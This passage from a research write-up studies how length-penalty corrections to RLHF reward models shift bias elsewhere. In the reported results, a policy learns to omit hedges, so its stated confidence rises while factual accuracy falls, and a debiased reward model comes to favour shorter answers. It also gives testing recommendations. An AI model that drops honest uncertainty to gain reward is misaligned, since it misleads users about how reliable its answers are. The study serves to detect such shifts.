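Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who looked only at length and that test would have judged the correction a success. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the changes.

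The policy plausibly loses accuracy because it learns to omit hedges. At $\lambda = 8$, deleting a ten-token phrase expressing uncertainty saves 0.8 points, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This may not account for all of the lost accuracy, because a shorter answer also leaves less room to recall and check facts.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The reason lies in how the starting model affects the result. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the ideal policy for a reward $r$ is

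$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one starting model pads its answers with repetition and another with honest caveats, the same length correction would make the first more concise and the second overconfident. A fixed test set would give the same result in both cases, because the reward model and the test answers are the same.

They also re-tested a published correction that estimates the effect of length from scores pooled over many prompts and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On school mathematics problems, one reward model became 3.6 points worse at picking correct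 answers. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

They recommend testing each correction by using the reward model to select among many answers or to train a policy briefly, with at least two starting models from different lineages. The test results should include changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Using two lineages would also help expose overfitting to a generator, because a correction fitted to one model's habits may fail on another's. Even a good result covers only the features that were measured.
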